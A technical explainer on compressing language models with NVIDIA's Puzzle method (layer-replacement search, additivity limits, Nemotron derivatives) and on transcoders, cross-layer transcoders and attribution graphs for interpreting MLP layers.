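To score a piece, Bercovich and colleagues put it into an otherwise unchanged parent and measure the KL divergence between the predictions of the modified and original models. They predict the damage to a complete model by adding up its pieces' scores. They also measure each piece's memory use and running time on the target GPU.

A mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, then chooses one piece per layer. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if piece $j$ fills layer $i$ and 0 otherwise. The problem is to minimise

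$$\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

subject to

$$\sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for every layer } i, \qquad \sum_{i,j}(m_{ij} + b\,k_{ij})\,x_{ij} \le M, \qquad \sum_{i,j} t_{ij}(b)\,x_{ij} \le T$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the piece's damage score, $m_{ij}$ the memory for its weights, $k_{ij}$ the memory for one text's stored keys and values, and $t_{ij}(b)$ its running time when the model processes $b$ texts at once. $M$ and $T$ are the limits on memory and time. A throughput target can also be converted to a time limit by dividing the number of tokens to process by the required speed. Larger batches usually raise throughput but need more memory for keys and values, so Bercovich and colleagues solve the problem for several values of $b$ and keep the best result.

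Suppose a model has only two layers, which take 10 milliseconds each, and the developer wants a total of at most 12. The library offers these pieces:

| Piece | Time | Damage score in layer 1 | Damage score in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 10 ms | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow MLP | 7 ms | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| No attention | 5 ms | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Three combinations are fast enough. Using a narrow MLP in layer 1 and removing attention from layer 2 takes 12 ms and has a predicted damage of $0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06$. Removing attention from layer 1 and using a narrow MLP in layer 2 also takes 12 ms but has a predicted damage of 0.08. Removing attention from both layers takes 10 ms and has a predicted damage of 0.09. The program picks the first combination because it has the lowest predicted damage.

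For a model with 80 layers, a solver finds a good answer in seconds. A developer can therefore build the library once and get a different model for each type of GPU by changing the limits. The pieces can be reused across these models, but each fits only the layer it imitates.

The selection makes a large difference. Before any further training, the chosen version of Llama 70B scored 78.4 on MMLU. A simpler method that handled the layers one at a time, giving each a share of the time and memory, produced an equally fast model that scored 70.7. After 10 billion tokens of further training, the chosen model scored 79.7, while a random combination of trained pieces scored 66.0.

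The choice of score also matters. Scoring pieces by KL divergence led to better models than scoring them by next-token loss. In a smaller experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Bercovich and colleagues scored pieces by accuracy on half of MMLU's subjects, which raised the finished model's accuracy on the other half from 64.9 to 66.2 but lowered its conversation score from 8.06 to 7.57.

### When the sum misleads

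Return to the two layers and suppose that layer 2's attention can supply information that layer 1's narrow MLP loses. Narrowing the MLP alone then costs only 0.02, because the attention fills the gap. Removing the attention alone costs only 0.04, because the full MLP leaves no gap to fill. With both changes, nothing supplies the information, and the measured damage might be 0.13. The interaction is the measured damage minus the two separate scores:

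$$K = 0.13 - 0.02 - 0.04 = 0.07$$

If the reverse arrangement has no interaction, its damage stays at 0.08, so it is now the better choice. The program would still pick the first arrangement because it uses only the separate scores.

The sum can also be wrong when the effects of two pieces on the logits add up, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. For example, a parent might give equal probability to the two tokens in its vocabulary, and two pieces might each raise the first token's logit by 0.4. Either piece alone then produces a divergence of 0.020. Together they raise the logit by 0.8 and produce a divergence of 0.078, nearly twice the 0.040 predicted by the sum.

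Xu and Yu (2026), in *When Does Blockwise Additivity Break?*, tested the additive assumption on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer model. The sum was accurate for random combinations that changed two to six layers, with a median ratio of measured to predicted damage of 1.00. They also compared the additive program with one that used measured interactions between pairs of pieces as well. For models that took at least 75% of the original running time, the two programs gave similar results after fine-tuning. At 60%, the additive program's model had a perplexity of 60.9, compared with 32.5 for the other program's model and 16.9 for the original.

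The additive program had removed the attention from nine layers in a row because each removal appeared to do little damage by itself. In two image models, Xu and Yu closed most of the corresponding gap by allowing at most two removals in any three neighbouring layers, a rule that needs no new measurements. Puzzle's target models are more than a hundred times larger than this Qwen model, so the sum may start to fail at a different point there.

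Developers care about the model they will have after recovery training, so even an accurate prediction of the divergence before recovery would not be enough. In *Which Signal Should Select a Compressed LLM?*, Xu and Yu (2026) built candidates from five Qwen and Llama models with up to 3 billion parameters, using two recovery methods for one model and so giving six settings. The divergence before recovery did not rank the good candidates significantly better than chance in any of them. In Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, removing attention from 16 layers produced a divergence of 0.29, compared with the 0.13 predicted by the sum, but accuracy fell by 4.0 points, close to the 3.2 predicted by adding up the separate drops.

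Testing each candidate on multiple-choice questions after 100 of the planned 2,000 recovery steps worked much better, ordering 80–94% of pairs correctly. This advantage did not hold up in a stricter test, in which Xu and Yu used the rule to choose from new pools of candidates. The chosen model was significantly worse than one from an ordinary search in three of nine cases, and better than all the models from those searches in only one.

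Their results do support replacing layers over deleting them. At the same predicted speed, every model they built from replacement pieces beat the models made by removing whole layers, even when they used Block Influence to choose which layers to remove. The margin was 0.4 to 4.5 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.0 to 6.6 points on the 3B model.

### Errors that pass between pieces

A known weakness of blockwise local distillation is that each piece is trained on clean vectors from the parent but, in the assembled model, receives the output of other pieces, including their errors. Suppose the piece in layer 1 always makes one coordinate 0.2 too large. A layer 2 piece trained on that output could learn to subtract 0.2. A piece trained on the parent's vectors can't learn this correction because the error is absent from its training data, and the error may grow as it passes through later layers.

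Bercovich and colleagues therefore finish by training the whole assembled model to match the parent. Their loss combines the KL divergence at the output with the cosine distance between the two models' hidden vectors at every layer. Adding the usual next-token loss made most results worse, possibly because the model began to overfit the retraining data, which differed from the parent's original data.

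They used 45 billion tokens to train the final Llama derivative, Nemotron-51B:

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 81.66 | 8.93 |
| Assembled pieces, before joint training | 78.39 | 8.67 |
| Nemotron-51B, after joint training | 80.20 | 8.99 |

The replacement blocks worked together fairly well even though each had been trained separately. In a model derived from Llama-3.1-8B, training them jointly afterward barely changed the MMLU score but raised the score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, from 7.29 to 8.25.

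Nemotron-51B retained 98.4% of its parent's benchmark accuracy on average and produced up to 2.17 times as many tokens per second on each GPU. The program had reduced computation only in the layers before 16 and after 42. When Bercovich and colleagues varied the speed target, the program removed attention entirely from some layers but never removed a whole MLP.

### Adapting the method to mixture-of-experts models

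NVIDIA later applied Puzzle to larger models with many experts per layer. In *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) reduced OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B to 88 billion parameters. They removed a quarter of the experts and limited 8 of the 18 full-context attention layers to the most recent 8,192 tokens.

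Their usual score compares the model's final vectors just before the output step. It did not suit the attention changes because most next-token predictions depend mainly on nearby text, so a piece could score well and still damage the model's use of a long document. They instead scored these pieces by accuracy on a test of reasoning over long documents. After distillation and reinforcement learning, the finished model processed 1.63 times as many tokens per second as its parent on long texts, and its average accuracy matched or slightly exceeded the parent's.

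Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, addressed the problem of interactions more directly. They compressed Nemotron-3-Super, a hybrid model with 88 blocks: 8 with attention, 40 with experts, and 40 Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text in a fixed-size state. The resulting July 2026 model has 75.3 billion total parameters, down from 120.7 billion, and uses 9.3 billion for each token, down from 12.8 billion.

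The method, Iterative Puzzle, compresses the model in rounds. Each round scores pieces inside the current model, selects a moderately smaller model, and trains it to match the original Nemotron-3-Super. The next round recalculates the scores so that they reflect the changes already made.

| Round | What became smaller | Recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert weights to 75% of the original, Mamba state from 128 to 96 channels | 24B tokens |
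| 2 | Expert weights to 60% of the original | 43.2B tokens |
| 3 | Experts active per token to 50% of the original, on average | 52.8B tokens |

The pieces in this model are pruned versions of the parent's layers, and the paper describes no local training before scoring. The layers recover from pruning while the whole model is trained, so later layers can adapt to earlier ones' errors. After the three rounds, the developers distilled the model further on longer texts and used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which had little effect.

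The search distributed the remaining capacity very unevenly. In Nemotron-3-Super, every expert layer applies 22 experts to a token, and each expert is 2,688 neurons wide. The capacity that layer $\ell$ keeps is

$$\rho_\ell = \frac{k_\ell\, d_\ell}{22 \times 2688}$$

where $k_\ell$ is the number of active experts and $d_\ell$ their width. A layer with 11 active experts of width 1,344 would keep a quarter. In the final model, $k_\ell$ runs from 4 to 18 and $d_\ell$ from 1,280 to 2,688, and the layers keep between 8.7% and 62.3% of their capacity, with an average of 30.9%.

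Here the search kept the most capacity in certain middle and late layers. In gpt-oss it kept more experts in the early layers, and in Llama 70B it preserved the middle layers. These models differ in design and in what the search could change, but the results are evidence against a general rule about which depths are expendable.

An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that single coordinates are poor units for dividing these layers. Nemotron's experts work in a shared space of 1,024 coordinates, and Bercovich and colleagues tried reducing it to 896 in an earlier version of the parent. Keeping the most active coordinates raised the loss from 0.937 to 1.024, while keeping a random selection gave a slightly lower loss of 1.013. Building 896 new coordinates, each a mixture of all the old ones, gave 0.979. The final model keeps all 1,024 coordinates, partly because current software would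 have required cutting them to 512.

### What the 75B model kept and lost

The compressed model averages 70.74 across the benchmark suite, compared with 71.93 for Nemotron-3-Super. NVIDIA's smaller Nemotron-3-Nano, with 30 billion parameters, averages 60.55, so compression filled a real gap in the range. The largest drops at 16-bit precision, along with some tests that changed little, were:

| Benchmark | Skill tested | Nemotron-3-Super | 75B model | Change |
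|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-V2 | Open-ended requests | 72.8 | 68.6 | −4.2 |
| SWE-Bench | Fixing software | 59.5 | 56.9 | −2.6 |
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 92.2 | 89.7 | −2.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 18.5 | 16.5 | −2.0 |
| MMLU-ProX | Knowledge in many languages | 79.5 | 77.5 | −2.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 83.8 | 82.4 | −1.4 |
| Multi-Challenge | Long conversations | 56.6 | 56.6 | 0.0 |
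| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 56.8 | 56.9 | +0.1 |

When the developers stored most of both models' weights in 4 bits, Arena-Hard still showed the largest drop, at 3.6 points. The next largest drops were 3.5 points on telecom customer-service tasks and 3.2 on graduate-level science questions with tools. The two models tied on AIME25 at this precision.

The compressed model's speed gain over the parent depends on the workload. On eight B200 GPUs, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 64,000, the compressed model produced 42,601 tokens per second and the parent produced 20,939. Both served each user at 100 tokens per second. The ratio is 2.03, although the paper's text gives it as 2.18. With prompts of 50,000 tokens and answers of 2,000, the ratio was 1.60.

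Memory savings matter more when a single H100 GPU processes texts of a million tokens. The parent's weights take up about 70 of the GPU's 80 gigabytes and leave room for one such text. The compressed weights take up about 44.5 gigabytes, which leaves room for eight.

To test whether separate rounds help, Bercovich and colleagues also applied the compression targets in a single round. The three-round model averaged 69.05 over ten benchmarks, 0.57 points higher than the one-round model's 68.48. The largest gains were 2.2 points on long-document reasoning and 1.5 on science questions, while two instruction-following scores fell slightly. The paper does not give the one-round model's training budget, so some of the gain could come from extra training between rounds. Still, the result suggests that single-round scoring was already a reasonable approximation at this level of compression.

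### Moving the prediction head

Nemotron-3-Super has a multi-token prediction head, an extra component that reads the main model's hidden vectors and drafts several future tokens. The main model then checks these tokens together, and each correct one saves a step. The average number of tokens accepted per check, called the acceptance length, measures how well the head's drafts match the main model's choices.

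Bercovich and colleagues attached the parent's unchanged head to the compressed model and found similar acceptance lengths. This component therefore still worked in a model with different weights and layer sizes. The test was demanding because the head would have failed if compression had rotated the residual stream's coordinates.

The head probably needed no adapter because the compressed model was built directly from the parent, has a residual stream of the same width, and started with the parent's weights in most of its components. The same probably applies to the experts that Klagges and colleagues moved between DeepSeek models. The paper gives no separate figures for the unchanged head, only the description "similar".

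The developers then trained the head further, mainly to cope with errors in its earlier drafts. The average acceptance length reached 4.34, compared with 3.45 for the parent and its original head. This improvement came from the new training, so it does not measure how well the head transferred. When each model used its own head, the compressed model's throughput advantage on long answers shrank from 2.03 times to about 1.5 times, because the parent gained more from drafting.

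In another experiment, Bercovich and colleagues made a still smaller model to read the prompt and pass its stored keys, values and Mamba states to the 75B model, which wrote the answer. They trained the two models together so that the states would match without an adapter. The pair averaged 78.7 on seven benchmarks, compared with 79.9 for the 75B model alone and 72.8 for the smaller model alone.

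## Transcoders as readable replacements for MLP layers

Puzzle's replacement blocks run more efficiently than the layers they imitate, but are no easier to understand. Transcoders replace MLPs with wide, sparsely active layers that are meant to be easier to understand. Researchers hope that each unit will represent something a person can recognise.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most of an MLP's neurons respond to a mixture of concepts, which makes the layer hard to understand one neuron at a time. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and lets concepts share them. This causes little interference because most concepts are absent from any given text.

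Suppose an MLP has two neurons, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and three topics that never occur together. Polish surnames set $n_1$ to 1, tax law sets $n_2$ to 1, and baseball sets both to 1. Someone who sees only that $n_1$ is active can't tell whether the text contains a surname or baseball. Three new units would separate the topics:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1-n_2),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2-n_1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1+n_2-1)$$

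The first is active only for surnames, the second only for tax law and the third only for baseball. A transcoder's units are meant to do the same on a much larger scale, but they read the MLP's input instead of its neurons.

### Equations, loss and sparsity

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, carried out the first thorough tests of the idea. Their transcoder takes the vector $x$ that enters an MLP and computes

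$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. A feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$), which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The training loss is

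$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so the transcoder learns to explain each output with few features.

This penalty also makes the active features too weak. Suppose a feature's decoder vector has length 1, its correct activation is 3 and $\lambda = 0.4$. The loss $(3-z)^2 + 0.4z$ is lowest at $z = 2.8$, so the feature contributes 0.2 too little. The TopK rule avoids this problem because it has no penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest activations, where $k$ is often 32 or 64, and sets the rest to zero. Another option, JumpReLU, leaves an activation unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise.

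A sparse autoencoder has the same two equations as a transcoder but a different target. It is trained to reproduce the vector it receives, so it describes what the model represents at one point. A transcoder is trained to produce an MLP's output from its input, so it describes a computation. Olah points out that an autoencoder with understandable features and a low error is a valid description of a vector's contents, but a transcoder can have both and still be unfaithful to the MLP's computation.

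The benefit is that transcoders make it much easier to trace how one feature affects another. An autoencoder feature before an MLP can influence one after it only through the neurons in between, and its effect changes with whatever else is in the input. With transcoders, feature $i$ in one layer directly contributes

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to feature $j$ in a later layer at the same token, where $d_i$ is the first feature's decoder vector and $e_j$ the second's encoder vector. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The dot product is a fixed property of the two features, so researchers can calculate it without running the model.

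Dunefsky and colleagues used the same method to see which tokens would activate a feature, multiplying the feature's encoder vector by the vector of every token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. For one feature, the highest scores went to name endings such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably detects Polish and similar surnames. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. The difference is too small to mean much, but the result suggests that imitating a computation does not make features harder to read.

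### Three changes to the design

With 32 active features, a transcoder's output can respond to changes in at most 32 directions of its input, while the MLP responds to many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added an ordinary matrix that carries the input straight to the output:

$$f(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

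The features of this skip transcoder only have to account for what the matrix can't. In Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features and 32 active, replacing an MLP with a plain transcoder raised the model's loss by 1.23%, compared with 0.73% for a skip transcoder. An autoencoder on the MLP's output raised it by 1.10%. Skip transcoder features were also slightly easier to describe. When a language model used short descriptions of features to pick out the texts that activated them, it was 80.9% accurate for skip transcoder features, 78.7% for plain transcoder features and 70.2% for autoencoder features. However, the skip matrix is dense and unlabelled, so the more of the MLP's output it accounts for, the less the readable features explain.

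A second problem is repetition. Successive layers often strengthen the same concept, and separate transcoders then give it a new feature in every layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The imitation of layer $\ell$'s MLP is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

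where $z^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. Ameisen and colleagues trained all layers together on the sum of their reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty. Given an analogy about Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen, separate transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which one Copenhagen feature after another became active. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer.

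The third design is motivated by the number of features that transcoders need. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found features that acted like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Covering every pair of final digits could take 55 features, but the model itself may use a few geometric operations.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, therefore replaced features with whole matrices:

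$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

Here $e_t$ and $b_t$ determine whether transform $t$ is active, $\phi$ is an activation function, and $U_tV_t$ is the matrix the transform applies to the input. A transcoder feature always writes in one direction, but the direction of a transform's output depends on its input, so a single transform could handle many related cases. The basic set has 31 transforms, of which the largest can write in 512 directions and the 16 smallest in 32 each.

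In one layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures had a lower reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, at equal numbers of active units. In a smaller model, the mixtures also matched the MLP's Jacobian better than transcoders did. The Jacobian is a matrix showing how much a tiny change in each input coordinate would change each output coordinate, so comparing Jacobians tests whether the replacement reacts as the MLP does. However, a transform has no fixed output to label, so Lindsey and colleagues had to train autoencoders on either side of the layer to see what a transform turned into what. Some of the results were unhelpful, such as a "France" transform that connected a France feature to a Paris feature. They present their results as preliminary.

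### Replacement models and attribution graphs

To build a full replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues run a language model with its MLPs removed and a cross-layer transcoder in their place:

1. Attention works as usual and adds its results to the residual stream.
2. At each layer, the transcoder reads the stream and computes that layer's feature activations.
3. The vectors written to this layer by its own and all earlier features add up to a substitute for the MLP's output.
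4. The model adds this substitute to the stream and moves on, so later features read a stream that already contains earlier errors.

The best transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and left about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unreconstructed. The replacement model built with it matched the original's top prediction on half of the test prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features, 235 of them active per token on average, left 21.7% unreconstructed.

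A replacement model that gives a different answer from the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues make a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the scale factors of its normalisation steps. They then freeze both at their recorded values and add error corrections (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). There is one correction for every layer and token position (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026), equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version of it.

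The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only because error terms correct whatever the features get wrong. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are right. The replacement model is useful because, with attention and normalisation frozen, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms.

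An attribution graph displays these sums. Each active feature, token, error term and likely output is a node, and the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total strength of the direct routes between them, including routes through frozen attention. Suppose a target feature has three sources. The first has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. The second has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, so it contributes 1.2. If an error term contributes 0.8, the target's total input is 4, and a fifth of it has no explanation.

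The full graph can have millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. It typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. In one example, the 18-layer model completed an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", given the first letter N. The graph had three main paths to the answer DAG, one from each of the last three words. Each path passed through features for saying that word's first letter in the right position. Features that detected the text was in the middle of an acronym also contributed to the answer.

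The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through the graph to the prompt's words rather than to error terms. On an example prompt, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 and separate transcoders 0.37. The open-source library *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with 70–80% of the variance explained.

These scores measure coverage, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs' predictions by intervening in the original model. They ablated one feature and measured the effect on another, and these effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence values. When they perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew with every further layer. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring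 steps than for a long chain of steps.

A graph built with frozen attention doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, a model will predict "Sally". The graph attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that attention picked out that word because it came after another "Aunt". Error terms can hide even more. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

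### Many features are neurons after all

Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoders did better on every measure than the model's own neurons when only the strongly active neurons were kept. Two studies from 2026 cast some doubt on that result.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, as in "the parents are". About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly with every other neuron set to its average. The same number of autoencoder features did no better. Earlier comparisons had measured the coordinates of the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Measuring the neurons themselves gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

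*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to see what they had found that the neurons did not already contain. A neuron in these models can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on different ones, so the comparison counts each neuron as two units.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors closely match the input and output directions, respectively, of the same neuron. The usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so matches this close are not due to chance.

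Neuron features are a minority of the features in a transcoder, but they are active far more often than the others. Two thirds of the way through each model, the figures were:

| Model | Share of all features | Share of feature activity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
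| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | 59.2% |

In early layers the share is much lower, and close to zero in some models.

Neuron features are also the most likely to reappear when training is repeated. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, 9,800 of them had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match, and slightly under half were neuron features. The 32-fold increase in width roughly doubled the number of repeatable features, to about the number of positive and negative neuron directions in the layer (20,480).

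Many of the remaining features had barely moved from their random starting directions. The training method may be partly responsible, because most of the active features did move in a transcoder trained with JumpReLU. Still, some of the labels people give these features may describe accidents of one training run.

The Jacobian results were similar. In the same layer, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The similarity was also about 0.3 with the neuron features alone, but only 0.05 with the other features alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the contributions of neuron features tied to arithmetic reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

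Shabalin and Piotrowski then built a replacement model directly from neurons by keeping the few dozen most active ones in each layer and setting the rest to zero. This alone did badly, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. But after they added a trained linear map to each layer's output, the model's KL divergence from the original fell below that of the transcoders, although its fraction of variance unexplained stayed higher. Transcoders therefore seem to use some of their capacity to reproduce parts of the MLP's output that have little effect on the prediction.

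The comparison favours neurons in one respect, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear maps partly to reduce the KL divergence. A transcoder trained only on reconstruction error lacks this advantage, and briefly training it in the same way might remove the difference. Google's Gemma Scope transcoders still did better than neurons on the replacement score for attribution graphs.

Transcoders have a clearer advantage on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, they picked the single unit that best distinguished the pair from either word alone, then looked at the text that activated this unit most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the word pair for 75.6% of the chosen transcoder units and for none of the chosen neurons. The neurons could still help detect the pairs, but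 none of them responded mainly to one pair.

Even this result depends on the type of transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained to work at several widths and 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder, although both detected the pairs about equally well. On 113 broader tasks, such as recognising sentiment or the language of a text, a model's best single neuron did at least as well as the best transcoder feature.

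The evidence suggests that transcoders add the most in early layers and for rare, specific concepts, and that in late layers much of what they find is already visible in the neurons. This evidence covers only dense models with up to 27 billion parameters. Experiments on mixture-of-experts models, the design behind most leading open models, are still preliminary.

### The reward for skipping steps

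Cross-layer transcoders can also learn shortcuts that don't match the original model's computation, as in the earlier example of the four-input network and its lookup table. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* attributes these shortcuts to common sparsity penalties, which increase little or not at all when an early feature also writes to later layers.

The penalty in the design by Ameisen and colleagues grows with a feature's activation multiplied by the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. Concatenating $N$ vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length $\sqrt N$, so a feature that writes to four layers has a combined length of 2, while four separate features, one per layer, have a total length of 4. A TopK rule only counts active features, so it doesn't penalize a feature for writing to more layers.

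The study's online account includes evidence from real models. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas separate transcoders trained under the same conditions had similar numbers in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's influence on the output came from features in the first two layers, whereas with separate transcoders, influence grew steadily with depth.

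The experimenters also compared explanations of how Gemma completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Separate transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs working together with features for words about selling. The cross-layer transcoder showed something closer to pure memorisation, with early features for particular words connecting almost directly to the answer. Suppressing the verb features made the model write "selling" instead of "sell" and had a similar effect on a licence the experimenters had invented. This is good evidence that the general features exist and that the cross-layer transcoder didn't capture them. How much of the licence the model has memorised is still unclear, because nobody knows the true circuit.

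Readers raised several objections in the discussion below the account. One reader argued that a single layer could compute the toy function perfectly well, so the missing step might not matter. The reply was that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original model got its answer, and that perfect reconstruction is not its purpose.

Another reader wanted to see the toy transcoder fail on inputs other than $+1$ and $-1$. A simple lookup table of the same kind does fail. Let its four features be

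$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3\big)$$

with one feature for each choice of signs, and let the answer be their sum. This agrees with the original network on all 16 normal inputs. But for $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the original's first neuron equals 2 and its answer is 1, while all four lookup features are zero. In this case the wrong mechanism also leads to a wrong prediction.

The experimenters' preferred remedy is to penalise each decoder vector's length separately, so that the penalty for writing to four layers is four times that for writing to one. A commenter who briefly tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers, so the square root is probably not the whole explanation. Another option is to limit how many layers ahead a feature can write, which would also reduce the compute needed for training.

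Olah proposes adding a term to the training loss that penalises the mismatch between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. In the absolute-value example, this removed the feature that had memorised a data point. Olah doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly, because superposition gives the MLP small side effects that a clean description should leave out.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found another sign of a problem in two open cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They describe this result as preliminary, and a transcoder that correctly represents a concept spread over several layers might produce the same pattern.

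### Replacing features with descriptions

If people understood a transcoder's features, written descriptions of them should be enough to run the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), of the research group EleutherAI, tested this on one MLP of Pythia-160M in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token, and had a language model write a one-sentence description of each feature from texts that activated it.

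Paulo and Belrose then replaced the transcoder's encoder with Llama 3 8B, which read each feature's description along with a piece of text and estimated, from zero to ten, how active the feature should be on the last token. After adjusting the estimates so that each feature was active about as often as it should be, they passed the 32 highest through the original decoder and ran the rest of Pythia to get its prediction. Testing 10,000 pieces of text took 327 million estimates.

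Simulating every feature from its description raised Pythia's loss to about its level after 10–15% of training. Setting the MLP's output to zero raised the loss by nearly the same amount, so the descriptions contributed almost nothing.

The main reason was that the simulator activated too many features that should have been inactive. It correctly identified only about 80% of inactive features, so it wrongly activated roughly 6,500 per token. Even at 99%, it would have wrongly activated more than 300, ten times the number that should be active. The adjustment removed most of these errors but also removed many correct activations. A description such as "words about law" may fit every text that activates a feature and also fit thousands of texts that don't.

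Llama 3 8B is weak by current standards. A better model would write and apply more precise descriptions, and could well beat the zero baseline. The experiment is still a useful warning that a feature label can look convincing beside a few examples but be far too imprecise to predict what the feature does.

### A smaller model or an instrument of study

In practice, a transcoder does not compress the model, because it is much larger than the layer it replaces, even though only a few dozen of its features are active at a time. The MLP in each layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, and the Gemma Scope transcoder for it has 262,144 features. Finding which features are active requires multiplying the input by the whole encoder matrix, which takes about 671 million multiplications per token, compared with 79 million for the MLP's three matrices together.

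Cross-layer transcoders are larger still because each feature needs a decoder vector for every layer it can write to. *CLT-Forge* describes one for Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. If every feature can write to its own and all later layers, the transcoder has about 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.8 billion in the MLPs it imitates, so it makes no sense as compression. Training it took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, which is a modest amount of compute for research.

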